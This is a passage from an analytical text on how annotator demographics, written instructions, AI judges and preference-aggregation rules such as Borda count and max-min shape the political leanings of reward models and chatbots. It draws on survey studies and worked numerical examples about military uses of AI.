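The experiment is a useful illustration but limited evidence about training. The juries chose between finished models, whereas annotators' judgements change how a model behaves. Kirk and colleagues also say that they cannot tell whether the groups had different tastes or talked about different things. If men ask more about one subject, they may pick the model that handles that subject best. Some of the apparent differences between groups in PRISM could also be noise. Mistral-7B rose seven places in the ranking when the researchers counted only people born in Africa, and Llama-7B dropped seven places among people born in Asia. But the middle of the ranking also changed a good deal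 from one random set of 100 participants to the next, and only 60 participants were born in Asia.

### How well demographics predict a person's choice

Average differences between groups are a poor guide to how any one member will judge a response. PRISM's participants scored responses from 1 to 100, and Kirk and colleagues found only very minor differences between demographic groups. Features of the response itself had clearer effects. A refusal to engage lowered the score by about nine points, a numbered list raised it by about seven, and a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions lowered it by about two. Together with length and a few others, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

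A survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a better idea of how much nationality matters. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had hand-picked three of the responses. Two expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and one was balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default response.

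Americans picked the default response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The difference of 26 percentage points between Americans and Indians is large for a survey. But suppose that somebody had to guess whether a participant from one of those two countries had picked the default. If each country supplied half the choices, the best guess without knowing the country would be right 52% of the time. Knowing the country would raise this to 63%. The share of the variance in that choice explained by country would be

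$$\frac{(0.61 - 0.35)^2 / 4}{0.48 \times 0.52} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7%. Some of that may be due to language instead of nationality, since participants read the responses in their own languages.

The choices between values varied even less by country. The researchers scored each choice 1 for the secular response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for a second dimension, which contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security. Scores varied widely within each country, but their distribution looked similar in all five. They clustered around the middle, but this doesn't prove that people like balance, because someone who picks the secular response half the time and the traditional one half the time gets the same score as someone who always picks the balanced one.

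The result is surprising because the two dimensions did explain differences between countries in the research they come from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts are the reason. The original researchers asked people about God, abortion and national pride, while the prompts in the newer study were requests for help with everyday tasks. Nationality might therefore predict judgements better on contested questions than on everyday tasks.

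Annotators' views on the issue itself are probably a much better guide to their ratings. In PARETO, people on the conservative side of an issue gave the conservative response an approval score 0.26 higher, on average, than people on the liberal side did. Stray and colleagues grouped these people by their position on one issue, rather than by age, sex or general politics. A developer concerned about responses on AI target selection would learn more by asking annotators for their views on target selection than by recording their demographics.

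The composition of a pool still matters. A weak influence on each choice can have a large effect on the total, because a shared leaning adds up over thousands of judgements while random differences between individuals largely cancel out. Annotators in an all-American pool would choose the default response more than half the time, and those in an all-Indian pool about a third of the time, even though nationality is a poor predictor of any single choice.

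### The responses that annotators get to compare

Annotators can only judge the responses a developer shows them. A language model usually generates these responses, and if they tend to express the same values, the annotators' views on other values never enter the data.

Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the prompts from their survey. In English, nearly all the responses were on the secular and self-expressive side of the balanced response. By the researchers' measure, the models matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When a model produced four responses to a prompt by the usual method of repeated random sampling, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers told the models to write four responses together and make them "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, so the models could write traditional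 responses but seldom did so by default.

The difference also affected training in one experiment, where the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on PRISM's prompts to give more traditional responses. When they used the original responses, the fine-tuned model gave the more traditional answer in about 56% of comparisons with the model before fine-tuning, only slightly better than chance. When they used the more varied responses, it did so in 81%. A perfectly representative pool of annotators would not have solved this problem, because people with traditional values could not have chosen responses that nobody offered them. Community Alignment therefore uses the method that produces more varied responses.

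Variety along general dimensions may not be enough on a contested question. Four responses about AI target selection could give different weight to tradition or personal freedom and still all state that a person must approve every strike.

### Selection tests and written instructions

OpenAI screened prospective annotators for InstructGPT to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses. Applicants flagged sensitive text, which included political as well as toxic or violent content, and ranked responses. The researchers did the same tasks and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time. They also graded answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

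Some of this screening is ordinary quality control, because an annotator who cannot tell a threat from a joke will produce poor data. But on a political prompt, low agreement with the researchers could mean either poor judgement or different politics, and the test could not show which.

The screening does not seem to have made annotators unusually alike. The screened annotators agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, while a second group, which OpenAI hired through the same companies without the test, agreed in about 77%. But most of the prompts were requests for things like stories and summaries, so these figures are weak evidence about political agreement.

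Meta tested whether annotators were paying attention. In a typical test, they saw a request for a school essay and four responses: an essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. Staff removed annotators who failed twice, and later also those who repeatedly gave poor explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them. These and other quality checks led to the removal of over 350 people. People of any political view would accept the correct answer to such a test, but requiring written explanations in English could still exclude people with sound judgement.

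Instructions can matter more than recruitment. Meta told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company or anyone else might value, so it makes sense to ask whether the annotator pool is representative. A developer can instead tell annotators exactly which political content to reward. If they comply, it matters much less who they are, because their judgements express the views of whoever wrote the instructions.

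The best-known example of political instructions comes from xAI, the company behind Grok. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal training documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. According to the article, which appears in BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*, xAI told its annotators, known as tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One document defined wokeness as being aware of important social issues, especially racial and social justice, but called it "a breeding ground for bias". Sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing the same reporting, says that reviewers had to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

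CBS News also reports that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. On its own, the rule about merit is a reasonable guard against false balance, similar in purpose to Wikipedia's policy of proportionate weight, but someone has to decide which debates have only one side with merit. Tutors who have just learned to treat attention to racial justice as a source of bias may decide differently from those who have learned to look for bias in every direction.

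The documents show what xAI wanted from its tutors, but not how the tutors responded or how much the model changed. Participants in the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall still perceived Grok as left-leaning. The tutors' work may have had little effect on the answers in that study, or other stages of training may have outweighed it.

Other companies have also given annotators political guidance. In 2023, OpenAI published part of its guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's responses. Under these guidelines, reviewers should not favour any political group, and the model should offer to describe the views of different people and movements on controversial topics. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the model should write one without adding qualifications. Google's researchers, as described earlier, taught annotators a version of Wikipedia's neutrality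 policy. These instructions are meant to produce even treatment and don't single out one ideology as a source of bias, but they still replace annotators' opinions with a standard the company chose. For example, an annotator who thinks that arguments for fossil fuels do harm would still have to reward a good one.

### Neutrality rules for government purchases

The US government has also tried to influence how developers handle contested questions. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The order describes neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion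 as its example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should put the principles into contracts. Agencies mostly rely on the seller's documents, such as its acceptable use policy and model description, and on a way for users to report responses that break the rules.

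The order and the guidance concern what a model does and what its developer intended, and do not require a politically mixed pool of annotators. A balanced pool would not guarantee compliance, and a company with an entirely one-sided pool could still comply if its instructions and later training produced acceptable responses. The order covers only federal purchases, but a developer that wants government contracts has some reason to write the same principles into the instructions for the models it sells to everyone else. The government's definition of neutrality would then affect the reward signal through the people who write the instructions, even if the annotators stayed the same.

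### AI judges

AI judges now do much of the comparing. They are fast and cheap, and can apply a long rubric to every comparison. CBS News notes that human reviewers and AI systems can work from the same kind of manual, so a company can give its AI judge the instructions it would have given its annotators.

Zhang and colleagues used a judge of this kind in their training experiments. They took PRISM's prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the responses in place of the original participants. They gave GPT-4o a definition of traditional and secular values and had it label which of two responses was more secular, or whether they were equal. They ran each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the results differed. They then marked the response that did best across all its pairs as the chosen one.

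The researchers also labelled 120 pairs by hand. The judge agreed with them 86% of the time about traditional and secular values, and 78% of the time about self-expression and security. Like OpenAI's screening test, these figures measure agreement with a small group of researchers. The researchers call this accuracy, which suits their purpose because they wanted a judge that applied their definitions.

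The definitions also contain judgements. The instructions to GPT-4o associated valuing security with "low levels of trust" and an ethnocentric outlook, in line with the academic research behind the categories. A person who cares most about a steady job and a safe street might not recognise themselves in that description, and might pick a different response as the one that expresses their values.

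Where the instructions leave room for interpretation, a language model judge relies on what it learned in training, including earlier annotators' preferences and patterns in its training text. Kirk and colleagues found a small example when they had GPT-4 Turbo sort PRISM participants' free-text descriptions of their ethnicity into categories. The model classified participants who wrote "American" as white. The researchers checked the categories by hand, corrected such errors, and cite this one as a reason to be careful about replacing human annotators with language models.

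An AI judge could also favour responses that resemble its own. If it shared the secular and self-expressive leaning that Zhang and colleagues found in 21 models' responses, it would tend to reject responses that many of their participants preferred. They did not test this, because they told the judge which values to look for.

A single AI judge that replaces all the annotators has the whole label share, one of the five kinds of dominance. AI judges can also agree with each other more often than people do, as the two in Anthropic's test of even-handedness did. High agreement is reassuring if the judges are right, but any leaning they share will affect nearly every comparison. The leanings of a thousand people differ, so some of them cancel out.

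A developer who checks a judge's verdicts against those of human graders has to decide which people to use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, checked their judge against the majority verdict of three human graders. On a question that divides people 70 to 30, a judge could match the majority every time and never agree with the minority. The developer could detect this by comparing the judge's verdicts separately with those of supporters and opponents, but only if the developer had recruited both and recorded each grader's position.

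## How pooling decides which group prevails

A reward model gives each response a single score even when annotators disagree, so training favours some annotators' judgements over others'. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons from a mixed pool of annotators ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average rate of winning against the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often.

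### A constructed pool of annotators

The prompt "Should armed forces let AI systems select targets?" came with three responses: for, against and balanced. In a constructed example of an annotator pool, half oppose AI target selection and rank the responses against, balanced, for. Another 30% support it and rank them in reverse. The remaining 20% put the balanced response first and have no preference between the other two, so their choices there split evenly.

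| Response | Wins against "against" | Wins against "balanced" | Wins against "for" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | – | 50% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Balanced | 50% | – | 70% | 0.60 |
| For | 40% | 30% | – | 0.35 |

Only a fifth of annotators rank the balanced response first, but it wins because everyone else ranks it second. A fitted reward model would score it about 0.14 above the response against and 0.69 above the response in favour. Training can magnify these gaps. If the three responses were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ were 0.1, the ideal trained model would give the balanced response about four times as often as the response against. It would almost never give the response in favour, which 30% of annotators rank first.

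To see why average win rates decide the order, consider when the fitting stops. It stops when no small change to any score would improve the fit, which for response $i$ means that

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,p_{ij},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators compared $i$ with $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of those comparisons that $i$ won. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict, and the right side is the number that actually occurred. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. The order of the scores has to be the order of the average win rates.

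With the neutral fifth fixed, the balanced response averages 0.60 however the other annotators divide. The response against averages the opponents' share plus 0.05, so it leads once opponents exceed 55% of the pool. In general, if a share $n$ of annotators is neutral in this way, one side needs more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{n}{4}$ of the pool to prevail. A bare majority is therefore enough when there are no neutral annotators, and neither side can overtake the balanced response once they make up 40% of the pool.

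These are shares of judgements, not of people. If each opponent in the original pool labels twice as many pairs as each other labeller, opponents' share of the labels rises from 50% to 67%. The response against then wins, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.57 for the balanced response. The winner changes once each opponent labels more than 20% extra pairs.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

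A slightly different pool, with 53% opponents, 27% supporters and 20% neutral annotators, shows what happens when annotators don't compare all pairs equally often. The response against beats the balanced response by 53% to 47% and the response in favour by 63% to 37%. Voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each alternative. But its average share across the two comparisons is 0.58, and the balanced response still has 0.60. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists ranking another option above the Condorcet winner among the known failures of Borda count that preference training inherits, though someone who values broad acceptability might call it a strength.

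The result depends on how often annotators see each pair. The response against gets a higher score than the balanced response if annotators compare those two more than about 1.7 times as often as either of the other pairs, because that direct comparison then counts for more. The response against also wins, by about 0.12, if annotators never compare the balanced response with the response in favour. No annotator's opinion has changed in either case. A developer who mostly asks about pairs that divide annotators closely, perhaps to avoid paying for obvious answers, could unintentionally move the reward signal from a compromise to the majority's favourite.

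Adding a response can have the same effect. If the original pool also included a second, clumsily written response against AI target selection, everyone would prefer the well-written one on that side, which would win all its comparisons with the clumsy one. The balanced response would win only half of its comparisons with the clumsy one, because opponents would still prefer the clumsy one. With all pairs compared equally often, the averages become 0.70 for the well-written response against, 0.57 for the balanced response and 0.40 for the response in favour. The side against prevails because the developer's model wrote two responses for it instead of one.

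Annotators could also exploit the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people voting under Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences. If half of the opponents in the original pool pretend to like the balanced response least, its average falls from 0.60 to 0.475 and the response against wins with 0.55. But if every opponent does this, the response in favour gets enough extra wins to come first, with 0.60. Paid annotators who see scattered pairs would find it hard to coordinate such a strategy, but it would be easier on a public voting site where a campaign could recruit supporters.

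These examples are simpler than real training. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets the reward model give each response whatever score fits best, whereas a neural network learns from thousands of prompts at once and often has one judgement per pair. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also notes, following Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless responses and keeps changing as developers collect data. The calculations show how a divided pool affects the scores, but a real reward model may not match them exactly.

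### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer to read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for students from low-income families. A minority needs that information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out, because each choice counts equally however strong the preference behind it. The researchers also prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

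In a small simulation of a similar situation, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. An option of 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half. Average value therefore kept rising all the way to 1, but the fitted scores closely followed Borda count, under which an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons and one above 0.8 wins only about half. The scores therefore favoured options that everyone found fairly good over options that half the population valued highly and the other half found worthless.

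Ignoring intensity can also hurt a compromise, as PARETO's ratings show. If a reward model learned to predict ratings instead of choices, its scores would approach each response's average approval across the pool. On the 0-to-1 scale, liberals gave the liberal response 0.75 and the balanced response 0.69, while conservatives gave them 0.47 and 0.68. Switching from balanced to liberal therefore gains 0.06 from each liberal and loses 0.21 from each conservative. With $p$ for the liberal share of the pool, the liberal response has the higher average when

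$$0.47(1-p) + 0.75p > 0.68(1-p) + 0.69p,$$

which requires $p$ to exceed about 78%. The conservative response likewise needs a pool that is more than about 78% conservative.

GPT-5.4's default response overtakes the balanced response earlier, at about 73% liberal, because conservatives dislike it less than the openly liberal one. In a 75% liberal pool, average approval would therefore select a response that leans towards liberals without arguing their case outright. These thresholds are rough because Stray and colleagues give the averages to only two decimal places, and rounding alone could put the 73% threshold anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The averages also cover 20 issues, so the threshold for any one issue could be quite different.

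Pairwise choices can produce a much lower threshold. If every liberal chose the liberal response over the balanced one and every conservative chose the conservative response, each side's 0.06 preference would count as much as the other side's 0.21 objection. Comparing those three responses equally often, the liberal response would win as soon as liberals passed 50%. The threshold rises if some people prefer the balanced response to their own side's. Let $q$ be the share on each side who choose their own side's response over the balanced one, and assume that nobody prefers the opposing side's response to either. The liberal response then wins when

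$$p > \frac{2-q}{1+q}.$$

If 80% of people choose their own side, liberals need two thirds of the pool to prevail. If only half do, no liberal majority is large enough. A developer can't calculate $q$ from PARETO's ratings, but could measure it cheaply and use it to estimate how far a politically uneven pool is likely to tilt the reward.

### Who would favour which military uses of AI

The constructed pool has more opponents than supporters of AI target selection, which might not be true of a pool that resembled the general public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint. Three of the uses directly involved killing. The table gives average ratings for those three and for one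 of the others.

| Country | Finding enemy supply routes | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
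| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

In every country, the average participant leaned towards accepting AI that identifies targets for people to strike. Autonomous killing was the least popular use everywhere, but only the British average fell below the midpoint. A pool of annotators from any of these countries would probably lean in favour on our prompt if they took "select targets" to mean listing possible targets. If they took it to mean choosing and attacking without approval, a Taiwanese or Chinese pool would still lean in favour, while a German or American pool would be close to evenly divided, which would give the balanced response its best chance.

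An average doesn't show how many people hold each view, however. American ratings of autonomous killing averaged 4.31, with a standard deviation of 1.97 on a scale only six points wide, so many people must have been far from the average. Answers also depended on wording. Participants agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.17 in Germany and 6.05 in the United States. Yet in both countries, the average rating for a battlefield system that kills without human intervention was slightly above the midpoint. The question described it as a defence system, which may explain part of the difference. An annotator pool could likewise reward opposition when a prompt asks about the principle and something closer to acceptance when it describes a particular weapon.

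Only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The best predictor of support was whether a participant thought that AI benefits society, followed by how willing they were to accept military force in general. People who choose to work on AI training may think better of AI than their neighbours do, which would push a pool of annotators towards support. But older participants were somewhat more supportive, and the annotators in published datasets are fairly young, which would push the pool the other way.

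The share of participants who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who gave no rating tended to be older, female or less educated, and to object more strongly in principle to autonomous killing. The averages in the table exclude them, so support in the whole population may be lower than those averages. The same could happen in a preference dataset if a developer lets annotators skip prompts they feel unsure about. The judgements on military AI would then come disproportionately from people who are comfortable with it.

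Machine-learning researchers are a separate pool whose views matter because they write the instructions and choose which annotators to hire. Baobao Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed them in 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed their peers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, especially logistics. The survey is old, and someone who refuses to build a weapon may not want to forbid it. Still, OpenAI graded applicants for InstructGPT's annotator pool by how well they agreed with its researchers. If a company did the same and its researchers opposed autonomous weapons, the annotators it hired could end up opposing them too, even if they came from a fairly permissive public.

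### Rewarding more than one acceptable answer

Choosing a different pool changes which group prevails but still produces one ranking. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked what a single ranking discards. They gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts based on local online discussions, including ones about religion, language and ethnic identity. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner.

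On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A method that kept only the most accepted response would have discarded the second. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can make people appear to agree, because they always produce a winner even when people would have accepted either response.

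The 79% figure doesn't show that distinct cultural viewpoints lay behind the acceptable responses, although some of the written explanations suggest it. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores every response, and the runner-up disappears only if later training optimizes strongly enough for the highest score. But their format is useful for contested questions because it distinguishes a response that people reject from one that they merely rank second.

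### Other ways to combine judgements

Developers have several alternatives to a single pooled score. Each changes who can prevail, and most need information that ordinary preference data lacks.

**Max-min objectives** reward a response according to the group that likes it least. Chua and colleagues cite one training method that does this, MaxMin-RLHF. The rule, applied to PARETO's averages, selects the balanced response, whose lower group average is 0.68, over Claude's default at 0.64 and the one-sided responses at 0.48 and 0.47. Its choice is the same whether liberals are 20% or 90% of the pool, because it ignores group size. These figures are ratings of finished responses, not results from a model trained on the rule.

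The main drawback of a max-min rule is also that it ignores group size. If one response scores 0.80 with 95% of people and 0.50 with the other 5%, and the alternative scores 0.55 and 0.52, the rule picks the alternative. That lowers the score by 0.25 for the large group and raises it by 0.02 for the small one. Someone must also decide which groups count, and the rule doesn't protect a group that nobody has identified.

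Modelling a distribution of rewards doesn't require dividing annotators into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. These criteria conflict on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 52% of such prompts when trained only on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both.

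The new models were not told which instruction each label came from, but the conflict showed in their scores. In one version, the text of the responses explained 0.53 of the variation in scores for the mixed labels, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone. The researchers then judged each response by the 1st percentile of its range of scores, close to the bottom, instead of the average. In the better-performing version, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13%. That version predicted which response annotators found more helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

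The annotators in this experiment differed in their instructions, not their politics, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about contested questions. In principle, judging responses by their lowest scores should favour balance, because a one-sided response should get a wider range of scores than a balanced one. The effect would depend heavily on the percentile chosen. PARETO participants gave very low ratings to 14% of the one-sided responses they read and 4% of the balanced ones, so only the one-sided responses would score very low at the 10th percentile, but both kinds would at the 1st. At the 1st percentile, a few people who can't tolerate hearing the other side could cancel the advantage of balance.

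**Margin regularization** keeps the single score but tries to make its gaps reflect disagreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a Llama model judge each pair of responses ten times and turned the split into a margin $m$. A unanimous verdict gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The penalty for each recorded choice becomes

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\bigr),$$

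so the reward model has to separate the responses further when the verdict was unanimous than when it was split.

To test the method, three people estimated how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several valid answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. On pairs from PRISM it rose from 0.472 to 0.658, but there were only 25 of these. The improvement is modest, and both the training margins and the test relied on guesses about what other people would prefer. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's judgements may misrepresent real populations. Asking several annotators about each pair would be better but expensive.

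A margin does not help a minority prevail either. When annotators compare only two responses, the one that most of them choose still gets the higher score, whatever the margin. The margin may, however, change how strongly later training favours that response. This could be useful on a question that splits people 55 to 45, where a large gap in reward would misrepresent the pool.

Training a model for **maximum equal approval** would aim directly at responses that both sides accept. Stray and colleagues have used the standard to compare existing responses, not to train a model. In their comparison, the balanced response was on the Pareto frontier for 85% of issues. Grok's default response was on it for only 5%, even though the two sides approved of it almost equally. A model rewarded only for a small gap in approval could learn to give responses like Grok's.

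The frontier is difficult to include in a reward signal because a reward model scores one response at a time, and the frontier depends on every other response the model might have written. The reward model could instead predict each side's approval and return the lower prediction. This is a max-min objective, which in theory usually leads to the same response as maximum equal approval. The developer would need to know annotators' positions on each issue and collect enough ratings from both sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that simulated survey participants, validated against PARETO, could evaluate new responses automatically. They also expect that opponents would penalise false claims and so keep responses accurate, but they have not tested this.

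**Separate models for each group** would avoid compromise. In PARETO's averages, giving liberals the liberal response and conservatives the conservative one raises each side's approval by 0.06 compared with the balanced response. That is a small gain for giving up a shared source of information, which Stray and colleagues consider a public good. Using separate models also assumes that the system knows which side a user is on, and a model trained to please that side would be designed to agree with its users.

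People don't sort neatly into two groups. In PARETO, views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the usual political divide. Building a separate model for every combination of positions on 20 two-sided issues would take more than a million models. A developer could instead train one model that takes the user's stated position as an input, but undecided users would have nothing to enter. Dividing users by country would be simpler, but Jungherr and colleagues found that most disagreement about military AI is within countries, so this approach would miss it.

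## What trained reward models and chatbots show

A chatbot may lean one way on a contested question for reasons other than its annotators' judgements. Its pretraining text may lean the same way. The developer may also have given annotators a narrow choice of prompts and responses, or written political rules that annotators and AI judges had to follow.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed. They could test the effect of annotators by training one language model several times on the same prompts and responses, judged by different people each time. To test pretraining, they could keep the judgements and change the language model. They could also keep the same judges and change the responses, as Zhang and colleagues did by making them more varied. To test policy, they would change only the written instructions. Outsiders can't run these experiments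 on commercial chatbots because they don't control the training. They can experiment on small open models or compare finished chatbots, which may differ in all four respects at once.

### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came closest to isolating the influence of annotators. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender and came from existing tests of harmful or biased output. An open model without safety filtering generated the responses, so annotators saw a wide range of problematic answers.

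About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated emotional awareness about 27% higher than liberals did, and black participants rated it 44% higher than white participants did. The group differences come from a regression on ordered categories, so the percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the ratings themselves. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

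The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven language models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score the trained models' answers, and in separate experiments they varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. The table gives the average difference across the seven models. The researchers report the group differences in percentage points, so 0.049 is about five points.

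| What changed | Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' politics | Liberal or conservative | 0.049 more emotional awareness with liberals |
| Annotators' ethnicity | White or black | 0.046 more emotional awareness with white annotators |
| Annotators' gender | Female or male | 0.035 less toxicity with women |
| Rating scale | Five-point or binary | 0.044 less toxicity with five points |
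| Disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 less toxicity with all ratings |
| Disagreement | All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 less toxicity with all ratings |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 less toxicity and 0.055 more emotional awareness with DPO |

Ali and colleagues conclude that the technical choices had stronger effects than the annotators' demographics. That is true of toxicity, although the rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender. Some of the technical effects may come from differences in the amount of data. Keeping only unanimous ratings would leave about 260 of the 1,761 responses, and the binary scale dropped every neutral rating. But data quantity can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings leaves one label per response and still worked almost as well as keeping them all.

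The annotators look more important when we compare the group differences with the total effect of training. DPO on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 0.24, and the difference between women's and men's ratings is about a seventh as large. DPO on the emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half as large.

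The finding of "more emotional awareness" also depends on the judgement of GPT-4o mini, which matched human experts 85% of the time. Conservative and black annotators had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than liberal and white annotators had. The conservative and black annotators may have applied a different standard, and they might prefer the models trained on their own ratings.

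The experiment shows that differences between groups of annotators can persist after training, but it did not measure whether a model favoured one side of a contested question. The two groups' training data also would not have covered exactly the same responses, because each person rated only five.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Another approach is to take finished reward models and compare their scores with public opinion. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models and American survey data covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores to percentages by the same exponential rule that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the match between a reward model $M$ and a group $G$ is

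$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\bigl(D_M(q), D_G(q)\bigr)}{N_q - 1}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_M(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the two sets of percentages, and $N_q$ is the number of possible answers. $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose the question is whether armed forces should let AI systems select targets, and the reward model scores "no" at 0.9, "unsure" at 0.4 and "yes" at 0. These scores become about 50%, 30% and 20%. If 20% of a group of people answered "no", 30% "unsure" and 50% "yes", then 30% of the answers would have to move two steps, so $W$ is 0.6 and the match is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

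How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was tested. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of demographic groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 in the American survey data. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The worst matches included certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

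That result doesn't necessarily mean the reward models favour Southern opinions. Scores that are close together turn into nearly equal percentages, which resemble a divided group's answers. A reward model that gave all three answers in the example the same score would match a group split 40–30–30 at 0.95 and a group split 80–10–10 at 0.65. People with strong ideologies may agree with one another more, which would lower their match with any reward model that scores the answers about equally.

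Elle also added text telling the reward models which group to represent. The text was a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the person's background with its answer. The effects were small, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without the added text. This is probably because reward models usually learn without any information about who the annotators were, though Elle did not test this explanation. Most of the results date from the third quarter of 2024.

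### What reward models inherit from pretraining

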